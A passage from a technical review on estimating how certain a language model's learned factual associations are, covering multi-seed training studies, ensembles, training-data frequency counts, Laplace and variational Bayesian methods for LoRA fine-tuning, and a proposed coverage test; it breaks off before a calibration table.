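A random seed is the number from which a training program generates its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the text. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT-Base, a 12-layer network that learns to fill in hidden words. The copies used the same books and Wikipedia articles but different seeds. Training one copy took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

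They then fine-tuned each copy several times on standard language tests and compared the resulting models' answers in pairs. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, pairs from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6% of examples and pairs from different runs on 90.1%. On harder examples, which models often get wrong if they rely on a common shortcut, agreement was 88.3% within a run and 81.9% between runs. Accuracy on these examples varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pretraining seeds.

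Sellam and colleagues also separated the effect of pretraining from the noise of fine-tuning. They measured gender bias in five fine-tuning runs per copy, and the copies' averages varied by about 0.11 around a mean of 0.45. The averages of five runs drawn at random from all the copies varied by only 0.05. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public collection of repeated training runs for models that continue a text, as GPT-J does. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Every run used the Pile. The seed changed the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences.

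Runs of the same size usually reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but they agreed much less on individual answers, so two runs with the same score can get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 to the end of training. If the runs picked each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

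Probes gave more stable results. Van der Wal and colleagues trained them to read seven properties, including parts of speech, named entities and topics, from the hidden states, and the scores were similar across seeds. All seven are general properties of language that occur throughout the Pile, so we can infer little from the stable scores about a fact that occurs in three documents.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size had a sudden jump in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Anyone who uses these runs to measure the spread across seeds has to decide whether to include such failures.

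No public collection of this kind contains models close to the size of GPT-J. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that Madaan and others trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds but had not released them.

### What recurs from run to run

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the PolyPythias runs differ in their predictions. For the same context, they compared the next-token probabilities of two networks, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

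$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_s p_\theta(s)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_{\theta'}(s)}$$

The measure is zero when the two networks agree on the probability of every token $s$. It is averaged over pairs of networks from five seeds and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text.

The networks grew more alike until about step 256, because all of them were learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart as they began to use context, even though every network's predictions kept improving. After that, the larger networks slowly became more similar, while the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had started.

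The networks disagreed most about rare tokens. They disagreed more about these tokens at the end of training than at the start, when every network gave nearly equal probability to every token. They also disagreed more about nouns, verbs and adjectives than about function words such as "the". We would expect this from the linear memory, whose variance falls with the number of exposures. However, a common token can complete a rare fact. "Paris" is common in web text, but the fact that some minor tower stands there may occur only once. Fehlauer and colleagues grouped their results by token, so the results don't show how disagreement about a fact depends on how often that fact occurs.

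Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for MLP neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted the average they got after randomly rotating the other models' layers, and called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

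Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and reports that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. Switching off universal neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse.

The networks may have learned the same facts despite these low percentages. The comparison can match neurons that are in a different order, but it can miss cases where one network uses ten neurons to do what another does with one. Since a typical fact involves many neurons, two networks could link the Eiffel Tower to Paris equally strongly without sharing any universal neurons.

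Attention heads recur more reliably across training runs when researchers identify them by what they do rather than by their position. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared at similar times in every seed, usually between training steps 512 and 2,000, but their position in the network varied more than their timing. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, like the order of MLP neurons.

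At a coarser level, the runs look almost identical. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured how similar each layer's representations are to every other layer's, and this pattern of similarities correlated above 0.99 between models trained from three seeds. Neither this similarity nor the near-total difference at a finer level predicts how much $a(\theta)$ varies for one fact, which would have to be measured directly.

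### Why researchers treat an ensemble as a posterior

An ensemble of separately trained networks is a set of points in weight space, whereas a posterior is a distribution. Variational inference gives one way to connect them. It picks the distribution $q$ closest to the posterior from a family that is easy to work with. Balabanov and Linander (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, start from this identity:

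$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\theta)\big) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Let $q$ consist of $M$ equally weighted, very narrow peaks at the weights $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_M$. Let the prior be Gaussian, with centre $\omega_0$ and variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight. As long as the peaks do not overlap, the part of the distance that depends on their positions is

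$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\Big(-\log p(D \mid \omega_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \omega_k - \omega_0 \rVert^2\Big)$$

Each peak appears only in its own term, so a researcher can minimise the sum by training $M$ networks separately. The first part of each term is the usual prediction loss, and the second is a penalty for moving away from $\omega_0$. If $\omega_0$ is zero, this penalty is ordinary weight decay.

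The argument has two weaknesses. It gives every network the same weight, although the posterior may put far more probability around one solution than another. Balabanov and Linander, like most who use ensembles, also leave out the term in the full objective that pushes the peaks apart. The variety in the ensemble then comes from the random starts and the order of the data, which are not guaranteed to reproduce the width of the posterior.

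Balabanov and Linander rely on earlier experiments with other networks, in which ensembles came closer to the posterior than methods that explore the area around a single solution. Those experiments used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws nearly exact samples from the posterior, as the standard of comparison. Balabanov and Linander could not run it on a language model because it takes too much computation, so nobody knows how close their own ensemble came to the posterior.

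### Variation that seeds leave out

All the networks in a multi-seed family train on the same corpus. If a single page in that corpus places a minor Paris tower in Rome, every network that memorises the page will link the tower to Rome, and the seed spread will be close to zero. A corpus collected a month later might have had a correct page, or no page about the tower.

If both the seed and the corpus vary, the total variance of the association strength has two parts. The first is the variance between networks trained on the same corpus, averaged over corpora, which can be estimated by changing only the seed. The second is the variance in average strength between corpora, which shows how much the association depends on which pages the corpus happened to include. Changing only the seed misses this second part, which in the linear memory was the whole variance for any fact that occurred in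 training.

A researcher could recover some of the missing variance by drawing a new bootstrap sample of the training documents for each network. A given document is absent from about 37% of the samples. If a fact appears in $k$ separate documents, all of them are absent from about $e^{-k}$ of the samples, which is 5% for three documents and 0.005% for ten. What the networks learn would therefore vary much more for rare facts than for common ones, as it should.

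Each bootstrap network trains on only about 63% of the distinct documents, so it may learn rare facts less well than the original model did. The bootstrap also counts copies as independent evidence, as the linear memory does, unless the researcher groups pages that share a source and draws whole groups.

### LoRA ensembles on Mistral-7B

Retraining becomes affordable if most of the network stays fixed. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes each chosen weight matrix and trains only a small correction to it:

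$$W = W_{\text{pretrained}} + BA$$

Here $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, so their product is a full-sized matrix described by few numbers. Balabanov and Linander added such corrections, with an inner width of 8, to the query and value matrices in the attention layers of Mistral-7B. Each ensemble member had about 3.4 million trainable numbers, roughly 0.05% of the model's parameters.

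Balabanov and Linander trained the ensemble members on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and compared single models with ensembles of 5, 10 and 20. The loss was almost the same for all three ensemble sizes. They conclude that five members approximate the posterior about as well as twenty. But the loss depends on the members' average prediction, so it could stop changing much after five members even if all twenty were much too similar to one another.

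By the sixth pass through the training questions, the ensemble was overfitting. It had become nearly certain of most of its correct answers and more confident in its wrong ones. For almost all of the wrong answers, however, the mutual information was high, which means that the members disagreed. A user could still have used this disagreement to flag most of the errors.

However, the members share every weight of the original Mistral-7B, including the MLP matrices that seem to recall facts. They also start as the same model, because $B$ is initially zero. If Mistral-7B links a tower to the wrong city and no training question concerns that tower, the members will probably agree on the wrong city. Another round of pretraining might have fixed the error, but the ensemble can't show this.

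Balabanov and Linander aim to approximate only the posterior given the fine-tuning data, with a prior centred on the pretrained weights. Even as an approximation of that posterior, the ensemble is likely to be too narrow for facts that the fine-tuning data don't cover. The true posterior stays as wide as the prior in directions of weight space that those data don't constrain. But the ensemble members start at the prior's centre and the penalty keeps them close to it, so their spread may be smallest where the posterior is widest.

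### Counting a fact in the training text

When a model's training corpus is open, researchers can count how often a fact occurs in it. Earlier studies found that models recall frequent facts better. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked how frequency affects the form in which a network represents a fact.

They used a method by Hernandez and colleagues that tests whether one linear map can stand in for the network's computation of a relation such as "plays the instrument":

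$$o \approx Ws + b$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state of the subject, such as Miles Davis, at a middle layer, and $o$ is the final hidden state from which the model produces "trumpet". To estimate $W$, the researchers calculated how small changes in $s$ affect $o$ and averaged the result over eight examples. They then used the map to edit the subject's hidden state to make the model name another musician's instrument. The share of edits that worked is the map's causality score.

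Merullo and colleagues counted how often about 10,000 subjects and objects occurred together in the same training sequence. For the OLMo models, they searched roughly 2 trillion tokens, which took about a day on 900 processors. For GPT-J, they used an existing index of the Pile.

The causality score of a relation correlated strongly with how often its subjects and objects occurred together ($r = 0.82$), and less with how often the subjects ($0.66$) or the objects ($0.59$) occurred overall. Average scores passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, which have public checkpoints, it made no difference whether a relation reached this count early or late in training.

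These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so GPT-J doesn't necessarily need 2,000 pages about the Eiffel Tower to link it to Paris. A model also doesn't need a linear map to recall a fact. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although its causality score was only 44% and the star and constellation pairs had occurred together about 21 times on average.

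Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate from the network how often terms occur in its training text, which would help with models whose training text is secret. They trained a regression on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, where it predicted how often an object occurs to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a regression that used only answer probabilities and accuracy. For how often a subject and object occur together, which is closer to the evidence for a fact, the linear maps gave little or no advantage over guessing the average. They scored 76% against 57% on GPT-J, with large error bars, and 68% against 67% on OLMo.

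Estimates for single facts can be far off. The regression estimated that "Princess Diana" occurs 5,826 times in the Pile based on the link between Prince William and his mother, but only 131 times based on the link between Prince Harry and his mother. The true count is 27,094.

Even an exact count is only a proxy for evidence. Merullo and colleagues cite a check by Elsahar and others which found that when a subject and object occur together, the text usually does state the relation. The exceptions matter more for rare facts, where a few mistaken counts can outweigh the real ones:

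- A page can state the fact in other words. "Gustave Eiffel's iron tower dominates the French capital" contains neither "Eiffel Tower" nor "Paris".
- A page can contain both names and contradict the fact, or concern something else. "The Eiffel Tower has a replica in Las Vegas" counts towards the wrong city.
- The evidence can be spread over several pages. If one page puts the tower on the Champ de Mars and another puts the Champ de Mars in Paris, together they establish the city without adding to the count.

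Copied pages cause the opposite problem, since they raise the count without adding evidence. A count of "Paris" also leaves out how many pages name Rome. A better measure would have a reader or a second language model judge what each page implies about the tower's location and which pages share a source.

The PolyPythias would allow a direct comparison between how often a fact appears in the training data and how much its strength varies across seeds, because their training data, the Pile, is public and searchable. A researcher could choose several thousand facts, count the pages that support each one, and measure how much $a(\theta)$ varies over the ten runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely for a single fact. If the strengths follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate. Averages over hundreds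 of facts with similar counts would be more precise and could show whether the spread falls as the count rises. However, the models have at most 410 million parameters and may know too few rare facts for this to work well.

### Tasks with an exact Bayesian answer

For some artificial tasks, we can calculate the right amount of uncertainty, which neither seeds nor counts give. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) calls such tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels", after the chambers in which engineers test aircraft under controlled conditions.

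One of their tasks uses a hidden one-to-one mapping between symbols. The prompt shows some of the pairs, and the network has to predict the partner of another symbol. Each pair shown rules out one possible partner. If there are 20 symbols and the prompt has shown four pairs, a new symbol has 16 equally likely partners, so the correct prediction has an entropy of exactly 4 bits. Another task is a regression with unknown coefficients, where the formula for the posterior is as simple as in the linear memory.

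If $z$ is the hidden mapping or the unknown coefficients, the correct prediction is

$$p(y \mid x, \text{prompt}) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\; p(z \mid \text{prompt})$$

with an integral in place of the sum for the coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues report that transformers succeeded on all four of their tasks. A network can therefore compute the right uncertainty about something it has to infer from its prompt.

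The posterior in this formula covers $z$, given the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly make no claim about a posterior over the weights. Training fixes $\theta$ before the prompt arrives, and the network uses the same $\theta$ for every mapping. If training went perfectly, networks from different seeds would all give the same 4 bits, so their spread would be zero. Success in a wind tunnel suggests that a network could handle an ambiguous prompt about Georgia well, but does not show whether its training data settle where the Eiffel Tower is.

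A researcher could adapt the idea by moving the evidence from the prompt into the training text. Suppose each invented tower stands in one of ten equally likely cities. Each document about a tower has a 90% chance of naming the right city, and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. Someone who knows these rules should give a city a probability of 90% if a single document names it, and 99.9% if two do. If two documents name different cities, each city should get about 48%.

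Averaging the predictions of many networks drawn from a good approximation to the weight posterior should reproduce these numbers. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds might fail badly, because if every member memorises a single document and gives the city it names a probability of 0.999, the average is also 0.999. The comparison is fair only if the networks could learn the error rate from their training data, for instance from several documents about each of thousands of other towers.

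### A proposed coverage test

Combining repeated training with invented facts can test any method that estimates the spread from one network. The studies above do not include this test, so what follows is a proposal.

The researcher invents 3,000 landmarks and divides them into six groups of 500. Each landmark gets 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 documents, depending on its group. She varies the wording of the documents and mixes them into ordinary text. She then trains two sets of small language models. In the first set, the models are trained on the same documents and differ only in their seeds. In the second, each model also gets freshly written documents about the landmarks, which adds variation that different seeds don't produce.

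For each landmark, $a(\theta)$ could be the score of the true city minus the average score of the other cities. She applies the method to one network to compute a 90% interval, which should contain $a(\theta)$ for nine out of ten new networks. She then counts how often $a(\theta)$ falls inside the interval for the networks she held back.

The network under study is itself only one draw, so the interval must allow for its variation too. Suppose $a(\theta)$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$ across runs. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$. Even if a method estimates $\tau$ perfectly, an interval of $\pm 1.645\,\tau$ around the studied network will contain only about 76% of new runs on average. A researcher should therefore widen the interval to $\pm 2.33\,\tau$ before judging the method. She should also repeat the test with different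 starting networks, because if the first one lies $2\tau$ from the average, even the wider interval contains only 63% of new runs.

The number of networks limits what she can learn about one landmark. With 20 held-out seeds, she should expect 18 hits, give or take 1.3, if true coverage is 90%, and 16, give or take 1.8, if it is 80%. These ranges overlap: a method with 80% coverage would score 18 or more about 21% of the time, and one with 90% coverage would score 16 or fewer about 13% of the time. She would need roughly 70 held-out seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of rejecting a method with 90% coverage.

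It is tempting to pool the landmarks, since 1,000 landmarks and 20 networks give 20,000 checks. But landmarks in the same network share its weights, so one unusual run can miss many intervals at once. If the hits for any two landmarks in a network have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ landmarks in each of $n$ networks are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent checks. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 20,000 checks are worth about 198, and the standard error of the coverage is 2.1 percentage points. That is enough to tell 90% from 80%. With $\rho = 0.5$ they are worth 40, and the standard error rises to 4.7 points. More landmarks would hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $n/\rho$.

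Nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for this kind of data. It repeatedly draws both the seeds and the test items with replacement, recalculating the result each time. Applied to the hits, it would give an error bar that reflects the small number of networks as well as the number of landmarks.

Pooled coverage can also hide errors that cancel out. A method that gives every landmark the same interval could reach 90% overall by covering nearly all the common ones and far fewer of the rare ones. The researcher should report coverage separately for each number of documents and check whether the intervals narrow as the real spread shrinks. She should also decide before training how to treat failed runs. If two networks in ten fail, as they did at the largest PolyPythias size, and their strengths fall outside the intervals, coverage can't exceed 80%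 even if the intervals cover the other eight.

A method that passes on small models might fail on GPT-J, because the spread changes with model size. In Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments, the larger models grew more alike late in training, but the smallest did not. Running the test at several sizes would at least show whether coverage improves or worsens as models grow.

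## Approximating the weight posterior from one trained model

A researcher with only one trained network has to work out which other weights would have fitted the training data about as well. Bayesian deep learning does this by building a probability distribution around the trained weights. Researchers have used such distributions almost entirely to correct a model's confidence in its answers. Measuring the certainty of an association would require replacing the answer with the association strength $a(\theta)$, which researchers have so far largely proposed rather than done.

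### A bell curve around the checkpoint

The Laplace approximation assumes that training stopped at a peak of the weight posterior, $\hat\theta$. The slope is zero at a peak, so close by, the logarithm of the posterior falls away roughly as a quadratic:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H (\theta - \hat\theta)$$

The matrix $H$ gives the curvature in every direction, so the distribution is Gaussian, as in the linear memory, with covariance $H^{-1}$. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights would make the data much less probable, and wide where it would make little difference.

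With a Gaussian prior of variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight, the prior adds $\lambda I$ to $H$. The data add the second derivatives of the training loss, which most implementations replace with the Fisher information:

$$F = \sum_n \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x_n, \hat\theta)}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x_n, \hat\theta)\; \nabla \log p(y \mid x_n, \hat\theta)^\top\big]$$

For each training input $x_n$, this matrix records how fast the model's predictions change as the weights move, averaged over the outcomes $y$ that the model itself expects. The true second derivatives can be negative if training has not quite reached a peak, which could produce a negative variance. The Fisher information is never negative in any direction. The covariance is then

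$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Laplace-LoRA (Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to the small matrices that LoRA adds during fine-tuning. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a benchmark of Bayesian fine-tuning methods. The benchmark's version also treats the network's output scores as a linear function of the weights near $\hat\theta$, which turns $\Sigma$ directly into a covariance for the scores.

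The same step works for any smooth quantity inside the network. Let $g$ be the gradient of $a(\theta)$ at the checkpoint, which lists how fast the association strength changes with each weight. Close to $\hat\theta$,

$$a(\theta) \approx a(\hat\theta) + g^\top(\theta - \hat\theta), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(a) \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g$$

If a network has two weights, with $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(0.04,\, 0.01)$ and $g = (1, 2)$, the variance is $1^2 \times 0.04 + 2^2 \times 0.01 = 0.08$, so the standard deviation is about 0.28. The second weight is known more precisely, but the association depends on it twice as strongly, so both weights contribute equally. If the two weights also had a covariance of $-0.015$, errors in one would partly cancel errors in the other and the variance would fall to 0.02. A method that stores only a variance for each weight would still give 0.08.

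If $a(\theta)$ is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", Laplace-LoRA already computes everything needed, because the covariance of the scores includes both cities. If $a(\theta)$ is instead the drop in that difference after erasing a component, the researcher would compute the gradient of the difference with and without the component and subtract the two. If a probe defines the component, she also has to decide whether to keep the probe's direction fixed or let it change with the weights. A list of the connections in a circuit has no useful gradient, since a connection is either on the list or not.

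### Memorised facts

The formula is exact for the linear memory, whose posterior is Gaussian, but it can be very inaccurate for language models because they output probabilities.

Suppose a network represents a coin's bias with a single weight, the log-odds of heads, and let $\lambda = 1$. If the network gives heads a probability $p$, each flip in the training text adds $p(1-p)$ to the Fisher information $F$. For 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails, $F$ is 2,500, and the formula correctly gives a standard deviation of 0.005 for the probability of heads.

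The network that memorised a single report of heads gives heads a probability of 0.999. That flip adds only 0.001 to $F$, so almost all of the variance in the log-odds comes from the prior. But a probability of 0.999 hardly changes when the log-odds change, so the formula gives it a standard deviation of only 0.001. The exact posterior under the same prior has a standard deviation of 0.19. If the network had been trained on 998 heads and gave the same probability, the formula would give 0.0007, so nearly a thousand times as much evidence reduces the standard deviation by less than 30%.

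Training went past the peak, which is the only place the derivation holds. With $\lambda = 1$, the peak after one head is at a much lower probability. Language models may memorise rare sentences in the same way. Measuring $a(\theta)$ by scores instead of probabilities avoids the tiny final number, but each exposure still contributes very little to $F$. The approximation therefore works poorly for facts that the network has learned with near certainty, which include most of the facts anyone would want to check.

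### What the compressed Fisher information loses

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has a Fisher information with about 280 trillion entries, far too many to store. The usual solution is Kronecker factoring, which approximates $F$ for each weight matrix by combining two much smaller matrices:

$$F \approx N\,(A \otimes G), \qquad A = \text{average of } kk^\top, \qquad G = \text{average of } \delta\delta^\top$$

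Here $k$ is the layer's input, $\delta$ is the gradient at its output, and $N$ is the number of examples. $\otimes$ means that every entry of $A$ multiplies the whole of $G$. Together, $A$ and $G$ have about 34 million entries.

For the second matrix of an MLP, $A$ is the same as the $C$ that ROME uses to edit facts, apart from its scale. Suppose the association depends on this matrix through one token with key $k$, and let $\delta_a$ be the gradient of $a(\theta)$ at the layer's output. Without a prior, the variance is

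$$\frac{1}{N}\,\big(k^\top A^{-1} k\big)\big(\delta_a^\top G^{-1} \delta_a\big)$$

The first bracket is ROME's measure of how familiar the subject is. The second is new and measures how well training determined the kind of output the association needs. It seems to solve the earlier problem that a thousand sentences about a tower's height would make its location seem well supported.

The factoring discards the information about which subjects occurred with which outputs. Suppose training contains 100 sentences about the city of one tower and 100 about the height of another. Suppose also that the two towers have perpendicular keys, that city and height have perpendicular output directions, and that each sentence adds one unit of information. The true Fisher information is 100 for the first tower's city and zero for the second's. The factors contain only the fact that each tower and each topic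 occurred in half the sentences, so their product assigns 50 units to each of the four combinations of tower and topic. With $\lambda = 1$, the second tower's city gets a variance of about 0.02 when it should be 1.

This loss matters much more here than for calibrating answers, because the association is the pairing of a subject with an attribute. A researcher could avoid the loss by computing how much each relevant training document contributes to $F$ along $g$, but that requires the documents.

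### Drawing whole networks

Instead of using a gradient, the researcher can draw complete sets of weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ from the approximate posterior, measure $a(\theta_s)$ in each, and report the standard deviation. This works for quantities without a useful gradient and can reveal effects too large for a straight-line approximation. She should use the same prompts and tool settings for every draw, or measurement error will add to the spread. Samplawski and colleagues average predictions over ten draws, but a standard deviation estimated from ten draws has a relative error of about 24% if the strengths follow a bell curve. Fifty draws would reduce it to about 10%.

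Sampling from a Gaussian over the weights can fail where the gradient formula succeeds, because some weights can change together without changing the network's output. Suppose a link's strength is the product $uw$ of a key weight $u$ and a value weight $w$, both equal to 1. A hundred observations with noise variance 1 determine the product well, but not how it divides between the two weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the gradient formula gives the product a variance of 0.01, which is about right. However, the Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ is still as wide as the prior in the direction that raises $u$ and lowers $w$ equally. A large step in that direction changes the product, since $1.5 \times 0.5$ is 0.75. Sampling from this Gaussian therefore gives the product a variance of about 0.51, roughly fifty times too large. The true posterior follows a curve along which the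 product stays nearly constant, and a Gaussian can't represent that curved shape.

The closest precedent for studying a network's internals this way comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2023) drew networks from several approximate posteriors and used feature visualisation to generate images that strongly activated chosen parts of each one. They trained a separate network to measure how different the images looked. The learned features varied more under Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units, than under MultiSWAG, which combines several training runs. Greater variety was associated with greater uncertainty in the output.

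Their work shows that one can compare internal features across posterior samples. But the amount of variation in the features depended on the choice of approximation, and the images can't establish which amount is right. A version for language models would measure how strongly each sampled network links the Eiffel Tower to Paris, a number that is easier to compare than pictures. It would still need an independent standard, such as the spread across separately trained networks.

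### Learning a spread during training

Variational inference can learn a full distribution $q$ over the weights while the network trains. In principle, $q$ stays wide for weights that the data do not constrain.

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, showed that this is practical for training a language model from scratch. Their optimiser, IVON, stores a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. At each step it draws a set of weights, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the mean and a running estimate of the curvature $h$. The standard deviation is

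$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h + \delta)}}$$

where $N$ is normally the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight decay. This is the Laplace formula for a single weight, since $Nh$ takes the place of the Fisher information and $N\delta$ that of the prior.

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on about 50 billion tokens and compared IVON with AdamW, a standard optimiser. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability.

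| GPT-2 size | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million weights | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million weights | 13.0 | 12.6 |

Training with IVON took nearly the same amount of computation, so one training run is enough to get a distribution over the whole network's weights. But a low perplexity doesn't show that the distribution has the right width. In an experiment with ImageNet photographs, IVON reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.066 to 0.022. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence. IVON's average weights alone reached 0.035, so about 70% of the improvement did not come from averaging over the distribution.

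IVON treats every weight as independent, so it also misses the kind of cancellation that reduced the variance from 0.08 to 0.02 above. Still, one could study associations directly by training a small GPT-2 with IVON, drawing 50 networks, and measuring the same few thousand facts in each. Shen and colleagues' method allows this, but their experiments concern predictions and training.

Most of the other work on language models restricts the distribution to LoRA weights, which makes it much cheaper. In BLoB, another method from 2024, the weights are

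$$W = W_0 + B(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot \epsilon)$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen pretrained matrix, $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Fine-tuning adjusts $B$, the means $A_\mu$ and the standard deviations $A_\sigma$ together. ScalaBL reduces the number of uncertain quantities further by adding noise only to a vector between $B$ and $A$, whose length equals the rank of the update.

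Three papers from 2026 change the form of the distribution:

- Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, learn a distribution over small matrices that generate $A$ and $B$, and pass it through a learned transformation so that it need not be Gaussian.
- Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, keep $A$ and $B$ fixed at test time and randomly switch the ranks of the update on and off. Training learns a probability for each switch. They call the method DALorRA.
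- Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, make the noise depend on the input. A small extra network sets its overall strength for each input, and larger adapter weights get proportionally more noise.

With DALorRA, the spread measures how much an association depends on parts of the fine-tuning update. If the adapter has no effect on the link from tower to city, switching its ranks off changes nothing and the spread is zero. A pretrained association can therefore have zero spread whether the model learned it from one page or a million.

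BaLoRA has a similar problem, because it adds noise only where the adapter has weights to perturb. Coscia and colleagues also write that inputs in the null space of $A$, which $A$ maps to zero, carry no uncertainty. This doesn't quite follow from their formula. If a row of $A$ is $(1, -1)$ and the input is $(1, 1)$, the two contributions cancel, but the noise in the two weights is independent, so it doesn't cancel. The variance along that row is twice the noise strength. Either way, the variance depends on the adapter's weights and the input rather than on how many documents support the fact.

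### Adding noise without further training

In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from a finished LoRA adapter and look for the most noise it can tolerate. Their method, TFB, first rewrites the adapter so that random noise spreads evenly over the output directions the adapter uses. A single number, $\sigma_q$, sets the noise strength in every layer. In Samplawski and colleagues' implementation, a binary search finds the largest $\sigma_q$ that keeps the loss on the fine-tuning data within 0.3% of its original value.

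Shi and colleagues prove that under mild conditions this search is equivalent to a form of variational optimisation. However, it finds the best distribution only within a very restricted family, in which all the adapter's directions get the same amount of noise. One association can therefore have a wider spread than another only if it is more sensitive to that noise. If the network depends equally on two associations, TFB will give them the same spread even if one has a thousand supporting examples and the other has one.

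TokUR applies the same idea to the pretrained weights, which makes it more relevant to the facts a model learned in pretraining. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, change each query and key matrix in the attention layers to

$$W = W_0 + U'\epsilon^\top$$

where $U'$ contains the output directions in which $W_0$ acts most strongly and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of one fixed strength. They generate an answer with the original weights, then use noisy copies of the model to calculate each token's total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with the entropy formula. The epistemic part measures how much the copies disagree. They sum each of the three over the answer.

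Zhang and colleagues tested how well the sums distinguish right from wrong answers to mathematics problems. The table gives the AUROCs for two Llama models, together with the best competing score for each test.

| Model and test | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.757 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.718 |
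| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.783 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.833 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.764 |

The scores do well on the harder test, but disagreement between the noisy copies rarely explains why. The aleatoric score does not require disagreement, yet it matches or beats the epistemic score in three of the four rows. The epistemic score was more useful for choosing among several answers to MATH500 problems. With 64 answers per problem, it helped the 8B model reach 60.9% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for the other two scores. Because the scores are sums over tokens, answer length could also explain part of the high AUROCs.

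A weight posterior should depend on the training data, but TokUR's noise does not. Its strength is the same for a famous fact and an obscure one. TokUR also adds no noise to the MLP matrices, which seem to play a large part in recalling facts. It measures something closer to robustness, as Komanduri and colleagues' test does, but TokUR perturbs attention weights instead of hidden states.

### How well the fine-tuning methods calibrate answers

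Samplawski and colleagues compared these methods under the same conditions on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They included temperature scaling, which has no distribution over weights and divides all of a model's output scores by one number chosen using separate questions. The table gives the ECE after fine-tuning on the ARC-Challenge science questions.

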